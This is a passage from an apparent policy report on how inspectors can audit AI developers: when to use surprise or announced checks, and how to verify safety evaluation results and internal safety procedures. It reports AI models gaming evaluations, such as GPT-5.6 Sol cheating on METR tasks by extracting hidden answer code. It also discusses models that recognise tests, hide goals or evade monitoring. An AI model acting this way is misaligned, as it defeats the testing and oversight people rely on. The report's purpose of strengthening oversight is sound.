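The table assumes a separate penalty for each violation. If the firm instead pays a single penalty of 5, however many violations the inspector finds, it will skip all 12 procedures under secret checks, because it saves 12 and loses only 5. If the inspector announces three checks, the firm will still follow those three procedures, because it keeps the savings from the other nine and pays no penalty. So an inspector should find out how the law counts violations before relying on secret checks.

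The EU's maximum fine is large enough for surprise checks to work on the example developer, which gains $38 million by skipping a one-week test. California's maximum fine is too small for either surprise or announced checks to work. The White House Accord has no fines, so auditors working under it would probably achieve more by announcing a shortlist of essential checks than by sampling thinly from everything.

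### What happens when firms know the date

A firm can also follow a procedure only on days when someone is watching. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found this pattern in American air quality.

US counties must keep the concentration of small particles in the air below national limits. Monitoring is expensive, so many sites take a sample only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each year's sampling dates in advance. To learn what the air was like on the other five days, Zou used 13 years of data from a NASA satellite that measures how much sunlight the particles block.

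Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and almost zero after a period of clean air. It is hard to think of an innocent cause that would follow a six-day schedule. The gap also disappeared when a monitor was retired, and there was none at sites that measured every day.

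Local governments seem to have helped reduce pollution on monitored days. They face penalties when a county breaks the limit, and they were 10% more likely on those days to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less. The satellite passes only once a day and cannot identify individual polluters, so Zou can't say which factories cut back. The average effect is small, but it was largest when a county was close to breaking the limit, which is when an accurate reading matters most.

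Measuring every day would have removed the opportunity, but it would have cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000. Daily measurement would not help if the inspected party could switch off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspiciously timed shutdowns and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

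Direct comparisons of announced and unannounced inspections are rarer, and their results conflict. In a randomised trial by Ehlers and colleagues (2017), inspectors made surprise visits to 12 Danish hospitals and announced visits to 11 others, using the same 113 quality indicators. They did not find more problems on the surprise visits. Given the margin of error, any advantage from surprise was at most little more than one percentage point.

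The US Food and Drug Administration got a different result when it stopped giving drug factories in India long advance notice of inspections, in a pilot programme that began in 2014. The share of inspections that ended with the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60%, the journalist Katherine Eban reported in her 2019 book *Bottle of Lies*. The pilot had no control group, and it came soon after the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in a case involving false data, so inspectors may have been looking harder anyway.

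The difference plausibly depends on how quickly each organisation could change what the inspectors came to see. A hospital can't fix poor organisation or train its staff in the few weeks before a visit. A factory can destroy an embarrassing test record overnight, and the foremen at Upper Big Branch needed only minutes of warning to improve the ventilation. Banks needed longer to cut dividends before a stress test, but they knew the date months ahead. If this explanation is right, surprise is worth its disadvantages when a firm could change or hide something within the notice period.

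### Should the Federal Reserve publish its models?

The best-documented dispute over whether to publish a test's content concerns the US bank stress tests. The Federal Reserve projects each bank's capital with 21 component models. Until 2025 it described the models' structure and main variables in general terms but kept many details secret. In December 2024 it promised more openness, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that the opaque models produced volatile results.

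The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients, and to invite public comment on important model changes and on each year's scenarios. The Fed argued that this would make it more accountable and allow academics and banks to suggest improvements. A bank could also work out in advance how a new line of business would affect its capital requirement.

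That last benefit matters because banks hold extra capital as protection against a bad surprise. If the earlier bank, with $100 billion of loans and a requirement of 8.5%, fears that next year's test could raise the requirement by a percentage point, it may keep another $1 billion of capital in reserve. Supporters of disclosure consider this wasteful because the money could support new lending. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led the opposition, values the reserve because it would absorb losses in a real crisis.

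Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected banks to move into assets whose risks the Federal Reserve's published models underestimate. If many banks bought the same assets, the whole system would be exposed to the same mistake. He also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Federal Reserve's models and neglect their own risk analysis. Public comment could make the tests easier over time, since banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favour. The Federal Reserve also could not make its models secret again once it had published them.

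In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams present a model in which secrecy discourages gaming but can also make a bank avoid worthwhile investments because it doesn't know how the regulator will judge them. Which effect is larger depends on the circumstances.

The Federal Reserve's models may also have been less secret in practice than either side assumed. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the published results of the 2013 and 2014 tests and found that, for banks that took both, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could learn a lot about its next result from the previous year's.

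Barr's worry that disclosure would increase gaming is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the increase would be. He complained that the proposal acknowledged an increase without trying to estimate it. His worry that the models would stagnate has better support, because the published model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did stagnate.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve Board kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could base new ones on models that took public comments into account (*Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Barr dissented because this froze the buffers at outdated levels (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026). A one-year freeze does little harm, but repeated freezes would be a serious problem.

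On 30 September 2026 the board adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the proposals, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), and Barr cast the only vote against them. It is too early to know whether banks will exploit the published models.

The board also decided that from 2028 it will base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. Each year the average moves by half the difference between the newest result and the one it replaces. If results vary independently from year to year, this halves the typical change in the requirement, which fits the reduction of about 50% that the Federal Reserve expects. Averaging could have given banks much of the stability they wanted without the board publishing any equations. But it would not have let banks see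 how the models treat a new kind of loan, or let outsiders find mistakes.

Even with open models, the Federal Reserve changes the date used in one part of the test every year. It applies a sudden market shock to the trading positions that large banks held on that date, and it proposed to choose the date from a wider window. A bank can rearrange its trading positions in days, so a fixed date would be especially easy to prepare for.

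Barr's solution was to separate the tests from capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. A bank would then have much less to gain from gaming the test, but a bad result would no longer raise its capital requirement automatically.

### What to publish and what to withhold at an AI lab

Publishing test questions does more damage in AI than publishing a stress-test model does in banking. If an inspector announces three procedures to be checked, the firm actually follows those three. But a developer that has seen 200 test questions about making a pathogen can train its model to refuse those 200, and someone who wants a pathogen will ask a different question.

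Leaked questions can also inflate a score. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a model may learn published answers without anyone intending it. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new questions to match a well-known test of school arithmetic. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new questions, though the leading models scored almost the same on both. An inspector can use the same comparison to detect a model trained to refuse only the published questions.

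The rules are a different matter, since a developer can't comply with a threshold it doesn't know. A reasonable division would be as follows.

| Information | Publish or withhold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories and danger thresholds | Publish | Developers can plan for them, and outsiders can object if they are too weak |
| Rules on testing effort and reporting | Publish | A developer can't later claim that it did not know which runs to report |
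| A few sample questions, with the scoring method | Publish | Outsiders can judge whether the test is sensible |
| The questions in current use | Withhold | Developers could train models on them |
| Which records and test runs the inspector will examine | Withhold until the developer has handed over a complete list | The developer would tidy up only those |
| The number of surprise visits each year | Publish | A public commitment makes it harder for the agency to cut back quietly |
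| The dates of those visits | Withhold | Staff could prepare |

Inspectors should still announce most visits, because they often need the developer's help. Repeating a difficult evaluation takes computing power, a special version of the model and staff who can explain it. Interviews are more useful when the right people are in the building. Written procedures take weeks to rewrite, so a developer gains little from a few days' notice, especially if it must keep old versions.

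Surprise is more useful for checking what is happening at the moment, such as which training runs are active, whether the monitoring tools cover them and who is responding to alerts. A company could close a monitoring gap like the one OpenAI had in 2026 for the length of an announced visit. Staff can also delete logs and internal messages quickly, but an inspector can safely announce the visit if an outside party already holds copies.

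Surprise visits also need a legal basis. No US agency has a specific right to make them, and the European Commission's formal requests give a provider some warning. Auditors hired under the White House Accord could write surprise visits into their contracts if the companies agreed.

Keeping questions secret requires a steady supply of new ones. A company may be able to record a test that runs on its own servers, so the inspector should treat those questions as known to that company afterwards. Suppose six companies each release four models a year and each test has 300 questions. A new test for every model would take 7,200 questions a year. If the companies don't share the questions they see, the inspector can use each test once at every company and would need only 1,200. A secure testing environment that hides the questions from the company would reduce the number further.

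### Objections to secret tests

*Outsiders cannot check a secret test.* A bad test could pass dangerous models or fail harmless ones for years without anyone outside the agency noticing. Publishing the scoring method and some sample questions helps, but the samples might be better than the secret questions. The agency should also have independent experts answer the secret questions without seeing the official answers, and publish how often the two sets of answers differ.

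The inspectorate can publish its test questions once it stops using them. To prove that it hasn't changed them, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before the test. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The inspectorate can't safely publish questions that would help someone make a weapon. For those, the public has to rely on reviewers with security clearance, which is a real loss of accountability.

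Tests contain errors, and a wrong result could cost a developer weeks of sales. After the inspector has recorded the score, the developer should be able to see the questions behind a bad result and challenge them. The inspector would then retire those questions.

If only the developer challenges the scoring, the result can become less accurate, for the reason Barr gave about banks. Suppose the danger threshold is 60% and a model answers 183 of 300 questions correctly, or 61%. The scorers mark six wrong answers as correct and six correct answers as wrong, so the recorded score is also 61%. The developer challenges only the six wrong answers marked as correct. The inspector accepts every challenge, and the score falls to 59%. Each correction was right, but the model now appears to be below the threshold when it is actually above.

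Someone independent should re-mark the whole test after a successful challenge, or at least a random sample of the answers that the developer did not dispute.

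## Checking the results of safety evaluations

Developers run most safety evaluations themselves, so an inspector usually has to check the developer's results. Suppose a developer reports in its system card that a new model completed 14 of 100 biology tasks, and its framework treats any score below 15% as a pass. The inspector can use six checks to judge how far to trust that 14%.

| Check | Record to demand | Sign of trouble | Innocent explanation to rule out |
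|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the tested model the one in use? | Fingerprints of the model files, dates, system prompts, active safeguards | The files differ, or training continued after the test | Engineers compressed the model to run it more cheaply |
| 2. Did the developer report every run? | The run register | More runs than the system card mentions | Crashes and trial runs |
| 3. Was the elicitation serious? | Settings and staff time for this test and for advertised benchmarks; transcripts | Less effort on the safety test; easily avoidable failures | The extra techniques don't help on this test |
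| 4. Did the method change? | The old and new protocols | A lower score that appears only under the new method | The new method corrects a mistake |
| 5. Was the test in the training data? | A search of the training data; scores on fresh questions | A gap between old and fresh questions | One set is harder |
| 6. Do the conclusions follow from the results? | Thresholds in a dated document | A threshold that the developer set or moved after seeing the score | The developer learned that the test was easier than it had thought |

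### Is the tested model the one in use?

The inspector should watch an engineer compute the digital fingerprints of the model file that the developer tested and the one on the servers that customers use. The fingerprints would differ if even a single weight had been changed.

A tester who reaches the model only through a connection to the developer's servers can't make this comparison and has to trust the developer about which model is answering. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to both the final model and a "railfree" version this way.

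Identical model files can still produce different scores, depending on the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message), the active safeguards and the time allowed for reasoning. The inspector should therefore compare these settings as well as the files. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 would have failed the file comparison, because the ranked version was not the one people could download.

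*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological safety tests of AI models. Under these criteria, a developer states whether it tested the same version it released and which safeguards were on during testing. If it tested only an earlier version, it estimates how the two differ in ability.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models with and without safeguards, since testing without them simulates a user who has found a way around them. But the version without safeguards can be less capable. OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards on two of these tests, perhaps because the extra training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities.

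If the fingerprints differ, the inspector can run the test on the released version and compare the scores. One run isn't enough to show whether the two versions perform differently, because two runs of the same model on 100 tasks often differ by 5 points.

### Did the developer report every run?

A *run register* is a time-stamped list of every evaluation run that anyone started, including failed and abandoned ones. Each entry should give the model's fingerprint, the test version, the settings, the score and, if the run stopped early, the reason.

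An inspector needs the register because scores vary by chance. If the model in the example really succeeds on 20% of its attempts, it should fail the developer's safety threshold. The standard deviation of its score on 100 tasks is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A single run will usually give a score between 16% and 24%. But a developer can run the test several times and report only the lowest score.

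| Independent runs | Average of the lowest score | Chance that at least one run is below 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 15% | 34% |
| 10 | 14% | 57% |
| 20 | 13% | 81% |

With ten runs, the developer has a better than even chance of getting a pass without falsifying anything. The average of all ten runs would fall below 15% less than once in 10,000 tries.

This calculation assumes that the model has a 20% chance of solving each task. In practice, it may solve some tasks every time and others never, in which case its score varies less. If it always solves 10 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the other 70, its average score is still 20%. But the lowest of ten runs then averages about 17%, and the chance of getting a pass this way falls to 6%. With a full register, the inspector can measure the real variation instead of assuming it.

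The register may be incomplete. Every run uses computing power, so the inspector can compare the register with the records of the system that assigns jobs to the company's chips. If 12 jobs opened the test's files and the register has 10 entries, the company has to explain the other two.

Many abandoned runs are harmless, since programs crash and engineers start trial runs to find faults. Most crashes are unrelated to the model's performance, so the partial scores of crashed runs should resemble the scores of finished ones. If nearly all the abandoned runs were heading for scores above 15%, technical faults are unlikely to be the reason.

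Testers can also change a result by leaving out individual attempts, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. Sol tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

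| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. A developer could have made the model look ordinary or extraordinary by publishing only one. The register should therefore include the rule for excluding results, dated before the first run.

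Recent proposals for reporting standards cover results that developers might leave out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, includes a question about whether the developer ran the test on earlier versions and omitted the results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends registering test protocols in advance and keeping results that show no effect.

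### Was the elicitation serious?

Developers know how to get high scores from their models, because they do it for the benchmarks in their launch announcements. The inspector can compare the effort put into one of those benchmarks with the effort put into the safety test, including the number of attempts, length of reasoning, tools and staff time.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change an evaluation's result. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Which figure matters depends on the danger being evaluated, because ten attempts help someone who can check each answer in seconds, such as a hacker trying out code, much more than someone who needs weeks in a laboratory to check each one.

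The inspector should then read transcripts of the model's failures. In the example, the model failed 86 of the 100 biology tasks. Suppose the inspector reads 40 of these transcripts, chosen at random, and finds that in eight the model ran out of time, gave its answer in the wrong format or lost its connection to a tool. If the rest are similar, about 17 of the 86 failures were avoidable. If the model solved a third of those tasks once the problems were fixed, its score would rise from 14% to about 20%, well above the threshold.

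Repairing the faults and re-running the tasks is better than relying on that estimate. A random sample can be enough if the problem is large. Thirty tasks would probably reveal a rise from 14% to 40%, but could easily miss a rise from 14% to 20%.

A developer may answer that it tried more attempts and better tools, which made no difference. This is often true, and inspectors can easily check it because those runs should be in the register.

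According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code of practice commits its signatories to elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Examples include more computing power during the test, better tools and extra training. The code's general principles, which the European Commission (2025) published with it, allow less advanced methods only if they can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Since "state of the art" is vague, an inspector could start by asking for the methods the developer used to get its best advertised score.

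Outside reviewers have criticized AI labs' elicitation as too weak. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) argued that weak elicitation led OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to underestimate their models, and that the companies published too little for outsiders to tell by how much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, objected that Anthropic had not used strong methods such as extra training to find out how well the model could conceal its reasoning.

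### Did the method change?

A developer can report a lower score because its new model is less dangerous or because it changed the test. To find out which, the inspector should test the new model with the previous protocol and, if possible, the previous model with the new protocol. The same comparison exposed the effect of changes to European banks' loss models.

Suppose a developer's old model scored 40% on a cyberattack test with a danger threshold of 50%. The developer then cuts the number of attempts per task, gets a score of 37% for its new model, and concludes that the risk has not increased. To make the scores comparable, the inspector tests the new model with the old number of attempts and the old model with the new number.

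| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 22% |
| New model | 55% | 37% |

The new model scores 15 points higher than the old one under either method, and the new method lowers both models' scores by 18 points. Under the old method, the new model is above the threshold.

The developer may have had a good reason to change the method. If so, it should have changed the threshold too. Because the new method lowers each score by 18 points, the old threshold of 50% corresponds to about 32%, and the new model scores above that as well.

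In a real example from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), OpenAI tested o3 and the earlier o1 on questions about faults in virology experiments, each with one correct choice. Both models scored 59%, so o3 looked no more capable. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder format in which they had to pick out every correct choice, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. The first format may have been too easy to show the difference between the models. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's use of the easier one was not evasion.

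The arithmetic is less tidy when the effect of one change depends on another. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-measured some models with each combination. These are its estimates of o3's time horizon:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| New software | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised the estimate by 22 minutes with the old software and by 41 with the new. The new software lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. These differences are uncertain (the 94-minute estimate could plausibly be from 49 to 171), and METR attributes most of the changes across models to the tasks and to chance. But an inspector who changed the tasks and the software one at a time, in only one order, would have got a single figure for each effect and not seen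 that it depended on the order.

The choice of method also affects how fast progress appears to be. GPT-5's time horizon was about 16 times that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 under METR's old method and about 59 times under the new one. METR made the change openly and considers the new tasks an improvement.

Honest corrections can also lower scores. In March, METR (2026) described fixing a mistake in its statistical model. The fix had reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A developer that makes a similar correction should be able to show the error and apply the fix to its older models' scores too.

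### Was the test in the training data?

An inspector should worry more about a developer that trained its model to refuse a test's questions, or to behave well in the test's particular scenarios, than about leaked answers. Such training makes the model look safer than it is. Leaked answers raise the model's score, and a higher score on a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look more dangerous, so a developer has little to gain from them.

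*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of models' resistance to misuse, explains that every published prompt or method makes it harder to show that a model was not trained on the test. The inspector can search the training data for the test's questions. Some test designers also put a *canary*, a unique string of random characters, in their files. If the model can reproduce the string, those files were probably in its training data. Neither check finds reworded or translated questions.

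Comparing scores on published and fresh questions, as the Scale AI researchers did, gives stronger evidence. If the model answers 30% of 200 published questions and 50% of 200 fresh ones, the gap is about four times what chance would typically produce. But the fresh questions might be easier. To check, the inspector can give both sets to human experts, or to a model whose training ended before the published questions came out. If the experts or the older model do equally well on both sets, difficulty does not explain the gap.

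A developer might also have removed dangerous biology from the training data as a safeguard. That should lower the model's scores on both sets, so it would not explain a large gap either.

### Do the conclusions follow from the results?

A developer that decides what a score means after seeing it can nearly always find a reassuring interpretation. The inspector should therefore ask for a document, dated before the first run, that states which results would count as dangerous. The developer can prove the date without publishing anything sensitive by giving an outside body the document or just its digital fingerprint.

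McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical developer. It registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level laboratory skills, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score would be weak evidence of danger and lead to further tests. The developer may change its interpretation later if it openly discloses the change.

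*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, calls registering analysis plans in advance "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It lists 29 kinds of choice that an analyst can make and finds that the scoring method alone can create or reverse an apparent safety effect.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Counting criteria met at least partly, the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of the 23 that applied, and the best-documented test in the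 Gemini report met five of 19. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met eight of 22.

All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value. The developers had written the reports before the standard existed. The reviewers also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other companies' reports would probably have done worse.

Readers can miss an alarming result when a report leaves out a relevant comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. (The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.) This doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, since written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory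 work hard. But readers needed the comparison to judge Google DeepMind's conclusion.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. The survey would therefore have produced a unanimous pass even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%.

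Five of the employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Following up only on the worrying answers is likely to correct errors in only one direction, as when a developer challenges only the marks that count against it.

The summary of the original review by METR (2026) lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. Anthropic told METR about the missing answer, so this looks like weak practice rather than concealment. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated research during months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original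 report's evidence alone. An inspector should record separately whether a company's conclusion is right and whether its evidence supports that conclusion, because a method that gives the right answer once can still fail the next time.

METR's March review had a similar outcome. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found significant problems in the reasoning. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out a hidden task. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected flaws in the other experiments.

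### How independent the outside reviews were

METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR lists 11 evaluation reports since January 2025. It produced eight in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic and the other three, all on Chinese models, without the developer's involvement. None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review of its risk report. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions and that Anthropic removed nothing. METR understood OpenAI's check to be about confidential information, but OpenAI says it usually reviews such reports for accuracy too. METR warned readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight. A veto can also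 distort the public record, since readers never learn of a review that a developer blocked.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had. An inspector who relies on an outside review should ask for this information and for the contract's terms on publication. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be free to choose their own measures, since a developer that picks the measure can influence the result without altering the data.

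Signatories of the EU code must send their report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The office can compare the report with the system card and with the developer's later statements.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions to the code's requirement to use outside evaluators. One is for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The other is for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. A developer that games its own benchmark could therefore avoid the outside test that might expose it, so the AI Office should check the scores before it accepts the second exception.

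### How much weight a clean result can bear

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, so a clean result may mislead even when the company is honest. The six checks can establish that a developer ran a test properly and reported it fully, but not that the model would act the same way outside the test.

As a rough illustration, suppose an inspector thinks before testing that a model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous tendency. If a test would reveal the tendency 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If the model can recognize the test, so that the test would reveal the tendency only 40% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. The result is still useful, but an inspector who ignored recognition would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of almost three.

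When a model recognises that it is being tested, bad results are less affected than good ones, because completing a dangerous task shows that the model can do it. This is a reason to give one well-documented bad result more weight than several clean ones, and to keep safeguards in place when a score is just below a threshold.

Evidence from ordinary use can partly make up for the weaknesses of tests. In its March review, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment, partly because the model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial. METR was more confident in its overall conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an inspector who has to judge a model before release doesn't have that evidence, and weeks without an incident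 are weak evidence about rare events.

A lack of visible problems can be a bad sign. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that the company's monitoring would catch something worse. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It concluded that a traditional test before release can't settle whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

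## Checking whether safety procedures were followed

A developer can run every safety test honestly and still break its own rules, for example by using a model inside the company before anyone has approved it. Such breaches are hard to prove because developers write their frameworks as statements of policy, with phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and "large-scale use". The inspector has to rewrite the framework as a list of acts that somebody either did or didn't do.

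### Turning a framework into a checklist

Each promise needs four entries: the required act, the person responsible, the deadline and the record the act should leave. If the developer can't help the inspector fill in all four, that is already a finding, because nobody could show whether the developer kept the promise.

In an invented example, a developer makes a one-sentence promise that contains four acts. The developer will not use a model with high cyberattack ability for large-scale agent work inside the company until its safety committee has approved this use and monitoring covers all of the work.

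| Required act | Responsible person | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the model's cyberattack ability | Head of evaluations | Before the first large-scale agent work | Signed rating that lists the test runs behind it |
| Switch on monitoring for all agent jobs | Head of security | Before the first large-scale agent work | The monitor's settings, with the date of each change |
| Approve internal use | Safety committee | After the rating and the monitoring, before the work | Minutes with names, votes and the evidence that members saw |
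| Review the monitor's alerts | Engineer on call | Within 24 hours of each alert | A ticket for each alert, with the decision and the time |

The promise doesn't include the 24-hour deadline, so the inspector has to get it from the company's internal procedures or ask the company to set one.

"Large-scale" also needs a numerical definition. An inspector can ask for the company's interpretation in writing before looking at any records, which avoids an argument over wording like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose this developer answers that large-scale means more than 100 agent jobs a day.

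The records then give these dates:

- 2 March: the head of evaluations signs the rating.
- 3 March: staff start 110 agent jobs, according to the system that assigns jobs to the company's chips.
- 4 March: the head of security switches on the monitoring.
- 6 March: the safety committee approves internal use.

For the week from 3 March, the job system lists 1,200 agent jobs and the monitor's log lists 1,020. The 180 jobs missing from the log include the 110 from the first day. The other 70 ran later, on a group of machines that the monitor did not cover.

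So the developer used the model for three days without approval and didn't monitor all of the work even afterwards. Yet its system card could truthfully state that the committee approved internal use and that the company monitors its agents. A reader would wrongly assume that approval came before use and that the company monitored all of the work.

The inspector should still ask for an explanation before recording a breach. The 110 jobs may have been trial runs with no connection to a network. A message from 3 March that describes them this way is good evidence, much stronger than a memo someone wrote after the inspector asked.

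No test of the model would have revealed any of this. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", such as judging a whole company by examining one component in isolation. They want audits to cover security practices and safety decisions as well as models.

### Which records to compare

Comparing two records is most useful when different people or systems made them for different purposes. The job system exists to allocate scarce chips, so engineers have little reason to edit its records to please a regulator. If the same manager or department wrote both records, as one department did at Daihatsu, their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

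| Compare | With | Sign of trouble | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates in the server records | Sign-offs | The approval came after the release | The committee approved by message and filled in the form later |
| Computing logs | The run register | A job opened the test's files but has no entry | An engineer was looking for a fault |
| Incident tickets | Reports to regulators | A serious ticket with no report and no reason for the omission | The incident fell outside the legal definition |
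| Access logs | Security claims | More people can reach the weights than the company claims | Someone has already withdrawn the extra permissions |
| Board minutes and papers | Public statements | Directors heard about a problem that the company publicly denied | The company fixed it in between |

Inspectors should make each comparison in both directions. They can find omitted runs by checking that each job in the computing logs appears in the register, and invented runs by checking that each register entry has a matching job. An inspector who samples only from the company's list can check its entries but will never find what was left out. The official hazard book at Upper Big Branch had this problem.

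Most incident tickets will have no matching report, which is usually fine because California defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. The inspector should find out who decided not to report, when, and why. The inspector should also compare the date a ticket was opened with the date the company says it discovered the incident. If staff opened a ticket on 1 May but the company told the state that it discovered the incident on 20 May, the state's 15-day reporting limit may have run out before the stated discovery date.

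Security claims can be accurate but misleading. Suppose a company states that 40 employees can copy its model weights, and its access system lists those 40 employees. The system also lists 25 automated accounts, whose passwords another 200 people can read. The inspector should count everyone who could reach the weights by any route.

Board papers are worth comparing with the safety team's own files. This could settle disputes such as the one over Helen Toner's allegation that OpenAI's board received inaccurate information about safety processes. The comparison will matter more once the board committees under the White House Accord begin to receive reports.

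### Waivers, late rule changes and staffing

A sensible procedure lets someone grant exceptions in an emergency. The inspector should ask for a list of every waiver that staff requested, including those refused, with the reason, the expiry date and the name of whoever decided. The expiry date matters because a waiver that never expires is in effect a change to the rules. If a committee granted all 20 of the requests it received in a year, and 15 of them came in the week before a launch, its approval had probably become a formality. Staff may also ask only when they have a strong case, so the inspector should read a few of the requests.

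Developers may also change the rules openly. Anthropic narrowed a security standard about a week before announcing that it was applying that standard to Claude Opus 4. California gives companies 30 days to publish changes, so a company could relax a rule on 1 June, release a model on 5 June and tell the public on 30 June. To catch this, the inspector needs dated copies of every version of the rules, preferably held by someone outside the company, and should check each release against both the rules in force when testing began and those in force on the release date.

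Staffing records can show that a procedure was impossible to follow. Suppose a company's monitor raises 300 alerts a day, a proper review takes 10 minutes, and two people do the reviews. That is 50 hours of work a day, or 25 hours for each reviewer. If every alert is still marked "reviewed", the reviewers can't have followed the procedure for all of them.

The inspector should also check whether the people named in the checklist still work there, whether anyone replaced those who left, and how much computing power the safety teams requested and received. Anthropic recently said that it moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. This is easy to test, since team lists from October and January should differ by about that many names, and the difference should remain in June.

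### Models in use inside the company

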